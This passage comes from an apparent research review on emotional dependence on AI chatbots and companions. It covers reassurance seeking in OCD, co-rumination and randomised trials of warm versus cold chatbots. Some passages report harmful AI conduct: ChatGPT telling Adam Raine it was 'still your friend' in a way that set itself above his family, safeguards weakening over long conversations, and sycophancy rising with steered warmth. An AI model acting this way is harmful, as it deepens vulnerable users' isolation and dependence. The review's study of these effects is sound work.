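But human fatigue may do less damage than Coyne feared. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) pooled dozens of studies and found that reassurance seeking had a correlation of 0.32 with depression but only 0.14 with rejection. The link with rejection was stronger when reassurance seekers reported the rejection themselves than when the other people did. Either reassurance seekers imagine some of the rejection or, as Coyne would say, the other people hide it.

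A chatbot also does nothing about the doubt that makes someone seek reassurance. In *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust* (Evraire, Dozois and Wilde, 2022), 110 couples kept daily diaries. When women with an anxious attachment style sought more reassurance, they trusted their partners less the next day. People can doubt an AI's kindness too. One person in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot support for people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, called the AI "a machine that validates everything I say". Someone who thinks this might stop asking for reassurance, or might need much more of it because each reply helps so little. Nobody seems to have tested which is more common.

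Coyne said that, to be protected, people need some support that their symptoms cannot threaten, and need others to tell them directly, without punishing them, when their behaviour becomes annoying or hard to understand. A patient chatbot provides the support by default, but gives the feedback only if its makers have built that in. Friends can fail at both. In an early study of Coyne's, people who spent twenty minutes on the phone with depressed outpatients gave unrealistic reassurance and useless advice, tended to feel worse afterwards, and were less willing to have further contact. They mostly kept these reactions to themselves during the call. A friend's limits can correct someone only if the friend is honest about them, but the friend in the example just stopped replying.

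### Why OCD treatment limits reassurance

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is a stronger reason to worry, because reassurance does harm even if nobody loses patience. People with OCD have intrusive, frightening thoughts and feel driven to relieve them by washing, checking or asking for reassurance. A man afraid he left the gas on asks his wife whether he turned it off. She says yes, but a few minutes later he wonders whether she actually looked.

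The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, would have him leave the house without asking. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains the current theory of why this works. The patient expects a disaster, waits, and sees that it doesn't happen, and gradually builds a second expectation that competes with the first rather than erasing it. If his wife answers, the uncertainty ends before he has learned anything. When relatives join in with the rituals, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well, so therapists try to get families to stop answering.

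The people around a patient normally limit this, because relatives tire and friends push back. Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a patient's surroundings leave in place. The amount of friction depends on how fast an answer comes, how certain it sounds, how closely it fits the fear, how hard it is to get and how many times the person can get it. The man's wife will answer once or twice, perhaps with some hesitation. A chatbot answers in seconds, and he can rephrase the question until the reply addresses his exact doubt.

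Zaboski and colleagues add that a person who answered like that would do the same damage, and that no study has yet tested whether an AI's reassurance interferes with this kind of learning. The evidence so far is mostly testimony. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from an online forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions that involved AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or getting it to make decisions. One wrote that friends probably thought they were better, "since I stopped annoying them". (Barkhuff reworded all the posts to protect privacy.) Because those friends no longer hear the questions, they have lost their best clue that something is wrong.

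Other posts were more positive. One person found that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering such questions. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year study of one author's own use of ChatGPT during panic attacks, reports that an answer could reassure the author and still leave them wanting to check again.

This does not apply to everyone who asks a chatbot for comfort. According to Barkhuff, 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives, and the same answer can affect people in opposite ways. *Position* (2025), a paper on how chatbots handle health questions, cites a 2016 study of people who looked up their symptoms online. Those with high health anxiety felt more anxious afterwards, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved.

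Even people with OCD may not find an AI's reassurance irresistible. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 of them for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. The participants valued reassurance from clinicians and felt that AI couldn't replicate it. The interviews took place in 2024, though, and both chatbots and people's habits have changed a good deal since.

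Zaboski and colleagues suggest distinguishing useful help from reassurance by asking how the person knows when to stop. Someone who wants help with a task stops when it is done, while someone who wants reassurance continues until they feel right. If the woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her sister, she will stop once she has a message to send. If she asks whether her sister still loves her, she will stop when she feels settled, and there may be no answer that settles her.

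### Going over it again together

Co-rumination is repeatedly talking through a problem, including its causes and consequences, with someone else. According to *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being*, researchers have found fairly consistently that co-rumination tends to go with closer relationships but also with more negative emotion. For example, two friends who spend every lunch break discussing one friend's awful boss may become very close without becoming any happier.

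Most of this research is about friendships between children or adolescents. Human friends can keep this up for months before one of them gets bored, so the contrast between tireless machines and people who set limits isn't simple.

Whether a chatbot co-ruminates depends on how it replies. *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition* distinguishes co-rumination from verbal rumination, in which one person keeps bringing up a problem and the listener doesn't encourage it. A chatbot that asks the woman every night how she feels about the quarrel encourages her to keep bringing it up. One that only listens doesn't, but listening may not be enough to help her. In research on verbal rumination, people who got good support were more satisfied with the friendship, but anxiety and brooding were high whether the support was good or poor. If this carries over to AI, a chatbot that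 listens better would leave her more attached to it and just as worried about her sister.

The evidence from AI partly contradicts this. In the comparison with journals, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* found that people gradually took on the chatbot's positive tone as they talked, especially when the topic was negative. Friends who co-ruminate make each other feel worse instead. But the study measured how people felt at the time, while the worry about co-rumination is that people have the same conversation over and over.

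Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it, for better or worse. This would reconcile the two sets of findings, but it is difficult to test from interviews because almost any outcome can look like an amplified version of how the person felt before.

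### Conversations that nobody ends

People eventually have to stop talking and sleep, but a chatbot can continue a conversation for as long as the user stays awake and resume it the next day. One woman described in the same paper on happiness spent 56 hours in one week talking to her AI boyfriend.

A chatbot's behavior may change over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. One plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on all the text so far, including its makers' instructions and its own earlier replies. After several hundred messages, the instructions are a very small part of that text, and most of the rest reflects the user's mood and the chatbot's agreement with it.

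*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbot safety, argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. It describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and less obvious harms such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. In a widely reported 2023 session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the disturbing replies came late in the conversation, so a test of one question and one answer would have missed them.

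The case most directly relevant to dependence is that of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT message from his family's testimony to the US Senate. In it, ChatGPT compared itself with Adam's brother, saying he had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." The chatbot offered its constant presence as a reason to trust it over his family.

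Diel and colleagues caution that individual cases and untested allegations in lawsuits don't represent users in general or prove what caused a death. But the cases and allegations do show that such messages can get past a company's safeguards. Patience contributes by allowing conversations to go on for the very long time it takes the safeguards to weaken.

### Do people start to look like hard work?

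Shi and colleagues focus more on the other people in the user's life. They argue that people often start confiding in an AI without meaning to. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, complains a little about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a warm reply. The worker now thinks better of AI as a listener and turns to it sooner next time. Meanwhile, friends, who are sometimes busy or distracted, start to seem slow and demanding by comparison. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make it easier to keep choosing the same way and harder to switch back.

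In a 28-day ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to open-ended conversations, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics.

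Conversation topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift, but it is less clear what the shift means. Participants said whom they would prefer, but nobody checked whom they then confided in. Answering that would require data on what heavy users actually do. Some participants may have found ChatGPT a better listener than they expected, and people might warm to any new confidant after confiding in it daily for a month. The fall in preference for humans is harder to explain in these ways, since people can come to like AI more without liking their friends less.

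The trial also didn't vary the chatbot's patience, so we can only guess that preferences changed because friends seemed less patient by comparison. Earlier predictions of this kind have a mixed record. Zaboski and colleagues note that the first research on internet use found signs of online contact replacing time with people, but that the same research group later reported that these effects had largely faded.

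The comparison also assumes that an AI is easy company. Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 16 users, most of them women, of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. Its constant availability attracted them at first, but it forgot things they had told it, and the app's filters made some subjects difficult to raise. They reminded it of past conversations, reworded their messages to get around the filters and lowered their expectations, which Lai and Cheon call "repair work". Some also disliked how soon it used pet names and declared its love, because they expected a relationship to develop gradually.

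## What happened when researchers assigned people to chatbots?

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or none. Most of these trials lasted between one and four weeks and asked for five or ten minutes of conversation a day. That is far less time than the heaviest users spend with a companion, and most participants hadn't sought one out. Unlike surveys and interviews, though, these trials can show cause and effect.

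### More time, more dependence

In the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chatted for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and had more trouble controlling their use. The coefficient for daily time was largest for emotional dependence, at 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. For loneliness, it was 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Participants chose how long to chat, so these are only correlations. The researchers adjusted for each person's starting score, but that can't account for what happens afterwards. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more, whatever effect the chatbot has on him.

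Average use was barely over the five-minute minimum, so a small number of people who chatted for much longer than everyone else probably account for much of the trend. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week with the chatbot, when it averaged 1.45 out of 5, close to the lowest possible score. Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no chatbot-free group for comparison, so the time of year could explain both changes.

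Researchers randomly assigned people to either type or speak to ChatGPT. For those who spoke, ChatGPT's voice was either neutral and businesslike or warmer and more expressive. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People with set topics followed a daily prompt, such as what they were most grateful for (personal) or how historical events shaped modern technology (impersonal).

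The results don't fit the idea that a more human-sounding chatbot or more intimate talk makes people dependent. Among people who spent equal time chatting, those using either voice were less dependent than those using text, and users of the warmer voice were the least dependent. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent. Among those who chatted for longest, impersonal conversation went with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, which is different from needing comfort in the middle of the night.

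Comparing people who spent equal time is a problem, though, because the type of chatbot changed how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text and 6.16 with the warmer voice, so someone who talked for six minutes a day was keener than most text users but about average for the warmer voice. The comparison is therefore between different sorts of people, which random assignment was meant to prevent. Text users may look more dependent partly because the comparison selects the keen ones.

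### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have more). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI that tries to befriend people can produce a mild version of this split.

The researchers needed to vary a chatbot's friendliness by exact amounts, so they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to those a language model uses to process text. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, increased its relationship-seeking behaviour and made it warmer, while subtracting it made the model colder. The trial used five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model as released) to +1 (very warm). Users can often override written instructions about a chatbot's manner by asking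 it to behave differently, but in simulated tests such requests hardly changed the steered model's behaviour.

The 2,028 people in the main trial talked to their version every weekday for four weeks, either about their feelings and personal lives or about UK policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (those above 0) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions below 0. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than at first and the others more so. Overall, they found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful.

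Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, the trial's measure of separation distress. Their ratings were 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Ratings also rose over the month in every group, and rose faster the warmer the AI was. People with relationship-seeking versions finished the month 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI company in future. They also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by.

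Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. They were also about to lose a task that paid £12 an hour and that 93% said they enjoyed. Losing the task may explain some of the general rise, but it doesn't explain the gap between the warm and cold versions, since the pay and the last day were the same for everyone.

Attachment rose with the chatbot's warmth up to +0.5, then fell. People also enjoyed this moderately friendly version most and came away from it keenest on AI company in future. The +1 version put some people off, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, more than halfway to the peak.

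The same steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of strengths than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore come from sycophancy rather than warmth, and the trial can't separate the two.

Leaving an AI with a cold manner also seems to upset some people. When the study ended, participants could finish straight away or take extra time to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. Users of the coldest version did so often enough that the average goodbye rate didn't differ between the warm and cold versions. At the coldest setting, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

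### How many people showed the split

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That figure covers every group in the trial, including people who debated policy with the coldest version, so it isn't the share of people whom a friendly AI made dependent. Ratings also vary randomly from week to week. If the changes were only random variation, roughly a quarter of people would fall into each of the four combinations of wanting the AI more or less and liking it more or less.

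Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since the wobble should affect them all about equally. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 people in every 100. Epidemiologists call this figure of 23 the number needed to harm. It was 11, or about 9 people in every 100, when people had a relationship-seeking version and also talked about their feelings, which is closer to how people use companions. "Harm" is a strong word here, because the pattern only describes the direction of someone's ratings, and a person could show it without caring much about the AI.

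The trial didn't detect any benefit or harm to psychosocial health from the warm versions. After four weeks, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact showed no clear difference between people with warm and cold versions. For emotional health, any difference in either direction was probably no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is tiny. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month.

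People who talked about their feelings for a month ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed policy seem to have improved, while those who talked about their feelings did not change. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have made people miss a benefit they could have had from something else. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them.

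### A classmate, a journal and a word game

Everyone in those two trials talked to a chatbot. Researchers need to assign some people to do something else to find out whether ten minutes with a companion is better for a lonely person than ten minutes spent another way.

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychology researcher at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and colleagues ran one such trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The 296 participants were all in their first term at university. For two weeks, some texted every day with another first-year student they didn't know, others texted with a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that the team instructed Sam to behave like a perfect roommate. Sam listened without judging, asked follow-up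 questions and could bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned days before. The team registered the study in advance, according to Li's thesis about the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025).

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate and by about 2% among both those who texted Sam and those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent roughly ten messages a day whether they were texting a classmate or Sam.

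The chatbot did leave students in a less negative mood than journaling did. Li had expected more from it, and gave Hepburn the example of someone who breaks down at 3 a.m., when a human partner would be groggy if woken. But the trial measured loneliness after two weeks and didn't look at particular nights, and a chatbot could help on a bad night without reducing loneliness.

Li's explanation is reciprocity. When the team had an AI model rate the conversations, Sam scored higher on empathy than the human partners, but students showed more empathy to each other than to Sam. With a chatbot, Li told UBC, "you never have the chance to give something back". If this is right, the limit of friendship that matters here is that friends have needs of their own, and their sleeping hours and short tempers matter little.

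The trial didn't test that explanation, because a classmate differs from Sam in many other ways. For example, two new students are going through the same thing, and either can suggest meeting up. Some pairs exchanged Instagram accounts and continued the friendship outside the app. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs carried on, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers. This counts somewhat against the claim that people prefer a partner without human limits, although nobody asked these students to choose between a classmate and Sam.

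The researchers warn against reading too much into the result, which doesn't show that chatbots do harm. Sam's users didn't get lonelier. The researchers recruited new students because starting university is often a lonely time, but a campus is also full of people to meet. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks companions might do more for people who are more isolated, such as elderly adults.

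Sam was built for research, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika itself in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with it or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika made no overall difference to people's loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Most people who try a companion because a researcher asked them to seem to feel no strong need to keep using it. The trial is weaker evidence about people who install one because they are lonely.

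Some of Guingrich and Graziano's participants did report effects on their dealings with family and friends. Those who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported bigger effects. These effects could be good or bad, because the researchers scored only how far each answer was from neutral. The trial was randomised, but the researchers couldn't assign people to see Replika as human, so this finding is a correlation.

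Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested directly for dependence in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*. They had 52 students in Singapore spend five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, with the order of the two weeks assigned at random. Average dependence on AI was 2.66 out of 5 after the chatbot week and 2.61 after the journal week, a difference that chance could easily explain. Self-esteem was slightly higher after journaling, but it was one of ten extra measures, and one small difference among that many isn't surprising.

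Lasting dependence would have been hard to detect in this trial. If a week with ChatGPT caused dependence that took more than a weekend to wear off, people who started with ChatGPT would have carried it into the journal week, bringing the two weeks' averages closer together. The questionnaire also covered generative AI in general, so students who rely on it for coursework could score highly in either week. The four-week study by Hwang and colleagues can't settle the question, because everyone in it used the same chatbot.

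### Wanting a person and getting an AI

The woman who has quarrelled with her sister might well prefer to talk to a friend at three in the morning, and write to a chatbot only because the friend is asleep. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. They then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference.

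People who had asked for an AI and got one enjoyed the conversation more, and found their partner more empathetic, than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI didn't rate it above the human partners for enjoyment or empathy, though they were somewhat more satisfied. An AI model that scored the transcripts gave the chatbots equal empathy scores with both groups, so the difference probably came from what people had wanted.

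After the conversation, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. If it carries over to ordinary life, someone who turns to a chatbot only because nobody is awake could become more likely to choose one even when other people are awake.

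It may not carry over in full, for two reasons. First, Shi and colleagues asked the question straight after the conversation, when it was still fresh. Second, the human was always a stranger, and people who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had expected. Disappointment with strangers may explain part of the gap. A woman who knows her friend well already has a fair idea of how much support to expect.

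### Taking the AI away

One trial did change people's access to AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

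Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and 46th percentiles of loneliness. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change measurably.

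Little of this can be about companionship. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of their conversation topics. Zhao and colleagues think that AI replaces small favours that people used to ask of one another. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A woman who gets her recipes from ChatGPT has one less reason to ring her sister, and if the two have stopped speaking, a call about dinner might help them start again.

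The trial by Zhao and colleagues provides the best experimental evidence so far for displacement, although its participants mostly weren't confiding in the AI. Its result seems to conflict with the Replika trial, in which ten minutes a day with a companion didn't make people lonelier on average. But the Replika trial gave people something new for three weeks, while the trial by Zhao and colleagues took away something they had used for months or years. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but the time they usually spent on AI each day made no difference.

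The result may be biased because participants knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may be inclined to report that it did them good. The comparison group's one-day break was meant to reduce this bias. About 42% of those in the two-week group who described their social lives afterwards reported little or no change. The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to manage without it would presumably have refused, so the trial probably missed the most dependent users.

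### What nobody has varied

A limited search found no trial that varied a companion's hours of availability, reply speed or patience. The trials here varied its warmth, voice, topics or memory, or replaced it with something else, and Zhao and colleagues removed AI altogether. In each of the other trials, the researchers asked everyone who had a chatbot to use it the same amount.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Contact with the AI |
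|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; topic | At least 5 minutes a day |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth; topic; memory | One conversation of 5 to 10 minutes each weekday |
| UBC | Chatbot, classmate or journal | At least one message a day |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | At least 10 minutes a day |
| Ho and colleagues | ChatGPT as a friend or journal | 5 minutes a day, between 8 and 11 p.m. |
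| Shi and colleagues | AI or human stranger | One 5-minute conversation |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | None during the break |

Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues had only one short conversation each weekday, far less than constant access, but separation distress still rose. A friendly AI can evidently make people want more of it without being always available. Round-the-clock access might have strengthened that desire, or it might have bored participants sooner, given how quickly the warm versions lost their appeal.

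Most people can listen to someone else's troubles for ten minutes a day without getting tired of it, so the sessions in these trials were far too short for a chatbot's patience to make much difference. In the UBC trial, first-year students who were strangers to each other kept texting for two weeks at about the same rate as the students who texted the chatbot Sam.

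## What do usage data show about heavy users?

In a trial, researchers may ask people to chat for ten minutes and then stop. To learn what happens when people use chatbots as they please, researchers have studied conversation logs, surveys and forum posts. These sources cover much heavier use than the trials did. But because people chose how much to use the chatbots, it is harder to separate cause from effect.

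### Who has the emotional conversations

The largest set of logs comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. Each day from late 2024, they identified the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. Anyone who made the list once stayed in the study as a "power user". The researchers also took a random sample of voice users for comparison. An AI model checked more than 3 million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

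Power users' conversations contained every cue more often, and some cues more than twice as often. But most power users rarely had emotional conversations. Among about 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most showed a typical cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, where a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. People can evidently talk to ChatGPT for hours without confiding in it, perhaps to rehearse for job interviews.

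The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. For those with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing each cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. This is some evidence against the idea that an always-available chatbot steadily draws people in. However, people entered the study on one of their heaviest days of use, so if those days also tended to be emotional, some decline was likely anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increases came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in people's lives.

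The list of heavy users in these logs counted only voice messages, so it left out people who only typed to ChatGPT, however much they used it. In a separate check of nearly 400,000 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, so the voice logs probably overstate how emotional ordinary use is.

Figures for Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, also suggest that emotional use is uncommon. *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (Axios, 2025) reports that 2.9% of interactions were "affective", a category that Anthropic defined to include coaching and advice about other people, so companionship makes up only part of that share. Users' language often became more positive during these conversations, and an Anthropic researcher told Axios that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring". But if the woman who quarrelled with her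 sister felt better after each of four nightly conversations, all four would look like successes on this measure, even if she was no closer to ending the quarrel.

### Companionship and small social networks

People go to Character.AI to chat with invented characters, so heavy use there is less likely to be office work. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 of its American adult users, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

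Overall, more intense chatbot use was associated with higher well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation of intensity. The intensity measure included pride in using chatbots as well as frequency of use, though, so it partly reflects enthusiasm. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others who used them equally intensely. For comparison, a social network one standard deviation larger was associated with a score about 0.5 points higher.

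The paper reports that this gap was wider among intense users. Among people with other main purposes, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity, while among companionship users it was flat. The gap therefore widened because heavy users with other purposes were better off than light ones, while heavy companionship users were about as well off as light ones.

Confiding looks more worrying, because companionship users who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being, by about 0.3 points per standard deviation of disclosure. Both this pattern and the previous one are based on roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship users from their descriptions. The donated chats also suggest another explanation for the link between disclosure and lower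 well-being. Of the conversations with high disclosure, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, and people in that much trouble have more to disclose and lower well-being whether or not the chatbot harms them.

People whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller were about three percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. But companionship use didn't seem to make up for having few friends, because it was linked to lower well-being about equally in people with small and large networks.

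In a study of Character.AI users published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, more intense use was associated with higher well-being in the study's model, and the link was stronger for people with small social networks (about 0.36 points per standard deviation, against 0.14 for those with large ones). Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), instead says that intense use among people with small networks was correlated with poor well-being. These people did have lower well-being on average, but the model's result doesn't support the claim that intense use is especially bad for them. It also doesn't show that companionship helps them, because it covers all uses of Character.AI.

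### Two years of Reddit posts

Aalto University's warning about companions that never tire comes from a study that followed people for longer. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with three other groups of Reddit users, who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. They matched people on how much they posted, the words they used and how often their earlier posts showed signs of distress.

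The researchers then used software to estimate how many posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. They compared changes between groups with a method called difference-in-differences. If the share of lonely posts rose by two percentage points among Replika users and by one point in a comparison group, they would attribute one point to Replika.

Replika users' posts expressed loneliness 63% to 106% more often than those of the comparison groups, and suicidal thoughts 28% to 52% more often. These percentages are large partly because such posts are rare. In the difference-in-differences analysis, the difference was 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points for loneliness, or about five posts in every thousand, and 0.61 to 1.39 points for suicidal thoughts.

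Much of the difference in loneliness apparently came from changes in the comparison groups. On the paper's measure of change, loneliness language barely moved among Replika users (0.03) but fell in the other groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). The finding is mainly that Replika users didn't share in this decline, rather than that they became lonelier after taking up Replika. That still counts as a harm if their loneliness would otherwise have declined too, but this is only an assumption in the study.

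Timing is a more basic problem. People often try a companion because something has just gone wrong, and matching on the previous year's posts can't account for a bereavement last week. Someone's first post in a Replika forum may also come months after they start using the app. And if the analysis included posts in the Replika forums, where people talk about why they wanted company, joining one would raise a person's count of lonely posts even if they felt no different.

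Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American users of AI companions. One said that she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put people first, but "I end up just being in bed alone", chatting with Replika. Her account is close to the worry that AI companions displace human contact, including the tendency to choose the easier option when tired. A widowed man had the opposite experience. His conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he used a character who resembled her to rehearse what he wanted to say, which helped him put his thoughts in order.

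### What people who feel hooked describe

Teenagers' accounts give the clearest picture of overreliance, although they cannot show how common it is. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) searched nearly 900,000 Reddit posts for signs of attachment, distress and overuse. They then used an AI model to identify posters who were probably aged 13 to 17. The model gave most weight to posters' statements of their age or that they were minors, and some to mentions of things like parents and exams. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

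Constant availability was one of the main themes, appearing in 1,553 of the posts. One user valued being able to ask for support "instead of waiting for permission, an appointment, or another person". The researchers reworded the posts to protect privacy. A teenager often can't see a therapist without telling a parent first, so a chatbot removes an obstacle that most adults don't face. Another user practised romantic conversations with an AI and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt.

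Harms came up slightly more often, with about 1,730 posts describing guilt, trouble at school, excessive screen time or loss of control. One person wrote of using a chatbot almost daily "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people", which closely fits the definition of problematic use. Another said that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, and that real people now found it harder to meet their expectations. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. That guilt came from the chatbot acting as if it had feelings, and had little to do with its patience or constant availability.

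Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, looked more closely at what people are hooked on. They analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who reported addictive use, and could assign 224 of them to a type:

| Type | Entries | What holds people |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Stories and characters they can shape without limit |
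| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A bond with a chatbot as friend, partner or therapist |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Following one question after another |

The worry about a friend who never tires applies mainly to the second type, which accounts for fewer than two in five of these entries. Escapist roleplay looks more like compulsive gaming or daydreaming. Some people in that group had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they used a chatbot, which then made their daydreams more vivid. Limiting how much a chatbot will discuss personal problems would probably do little for them.

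Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55.3% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32.0% described conflict with other parts of life, and 22.8% described trying to cut down and failing. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. The entries came from people who had already called their use addictive, many of them in forums about quitting, so the percentages can't be applied to the typical user. But the entries do show that some people report harm well beyond fondness or a high score on a questionnaire.

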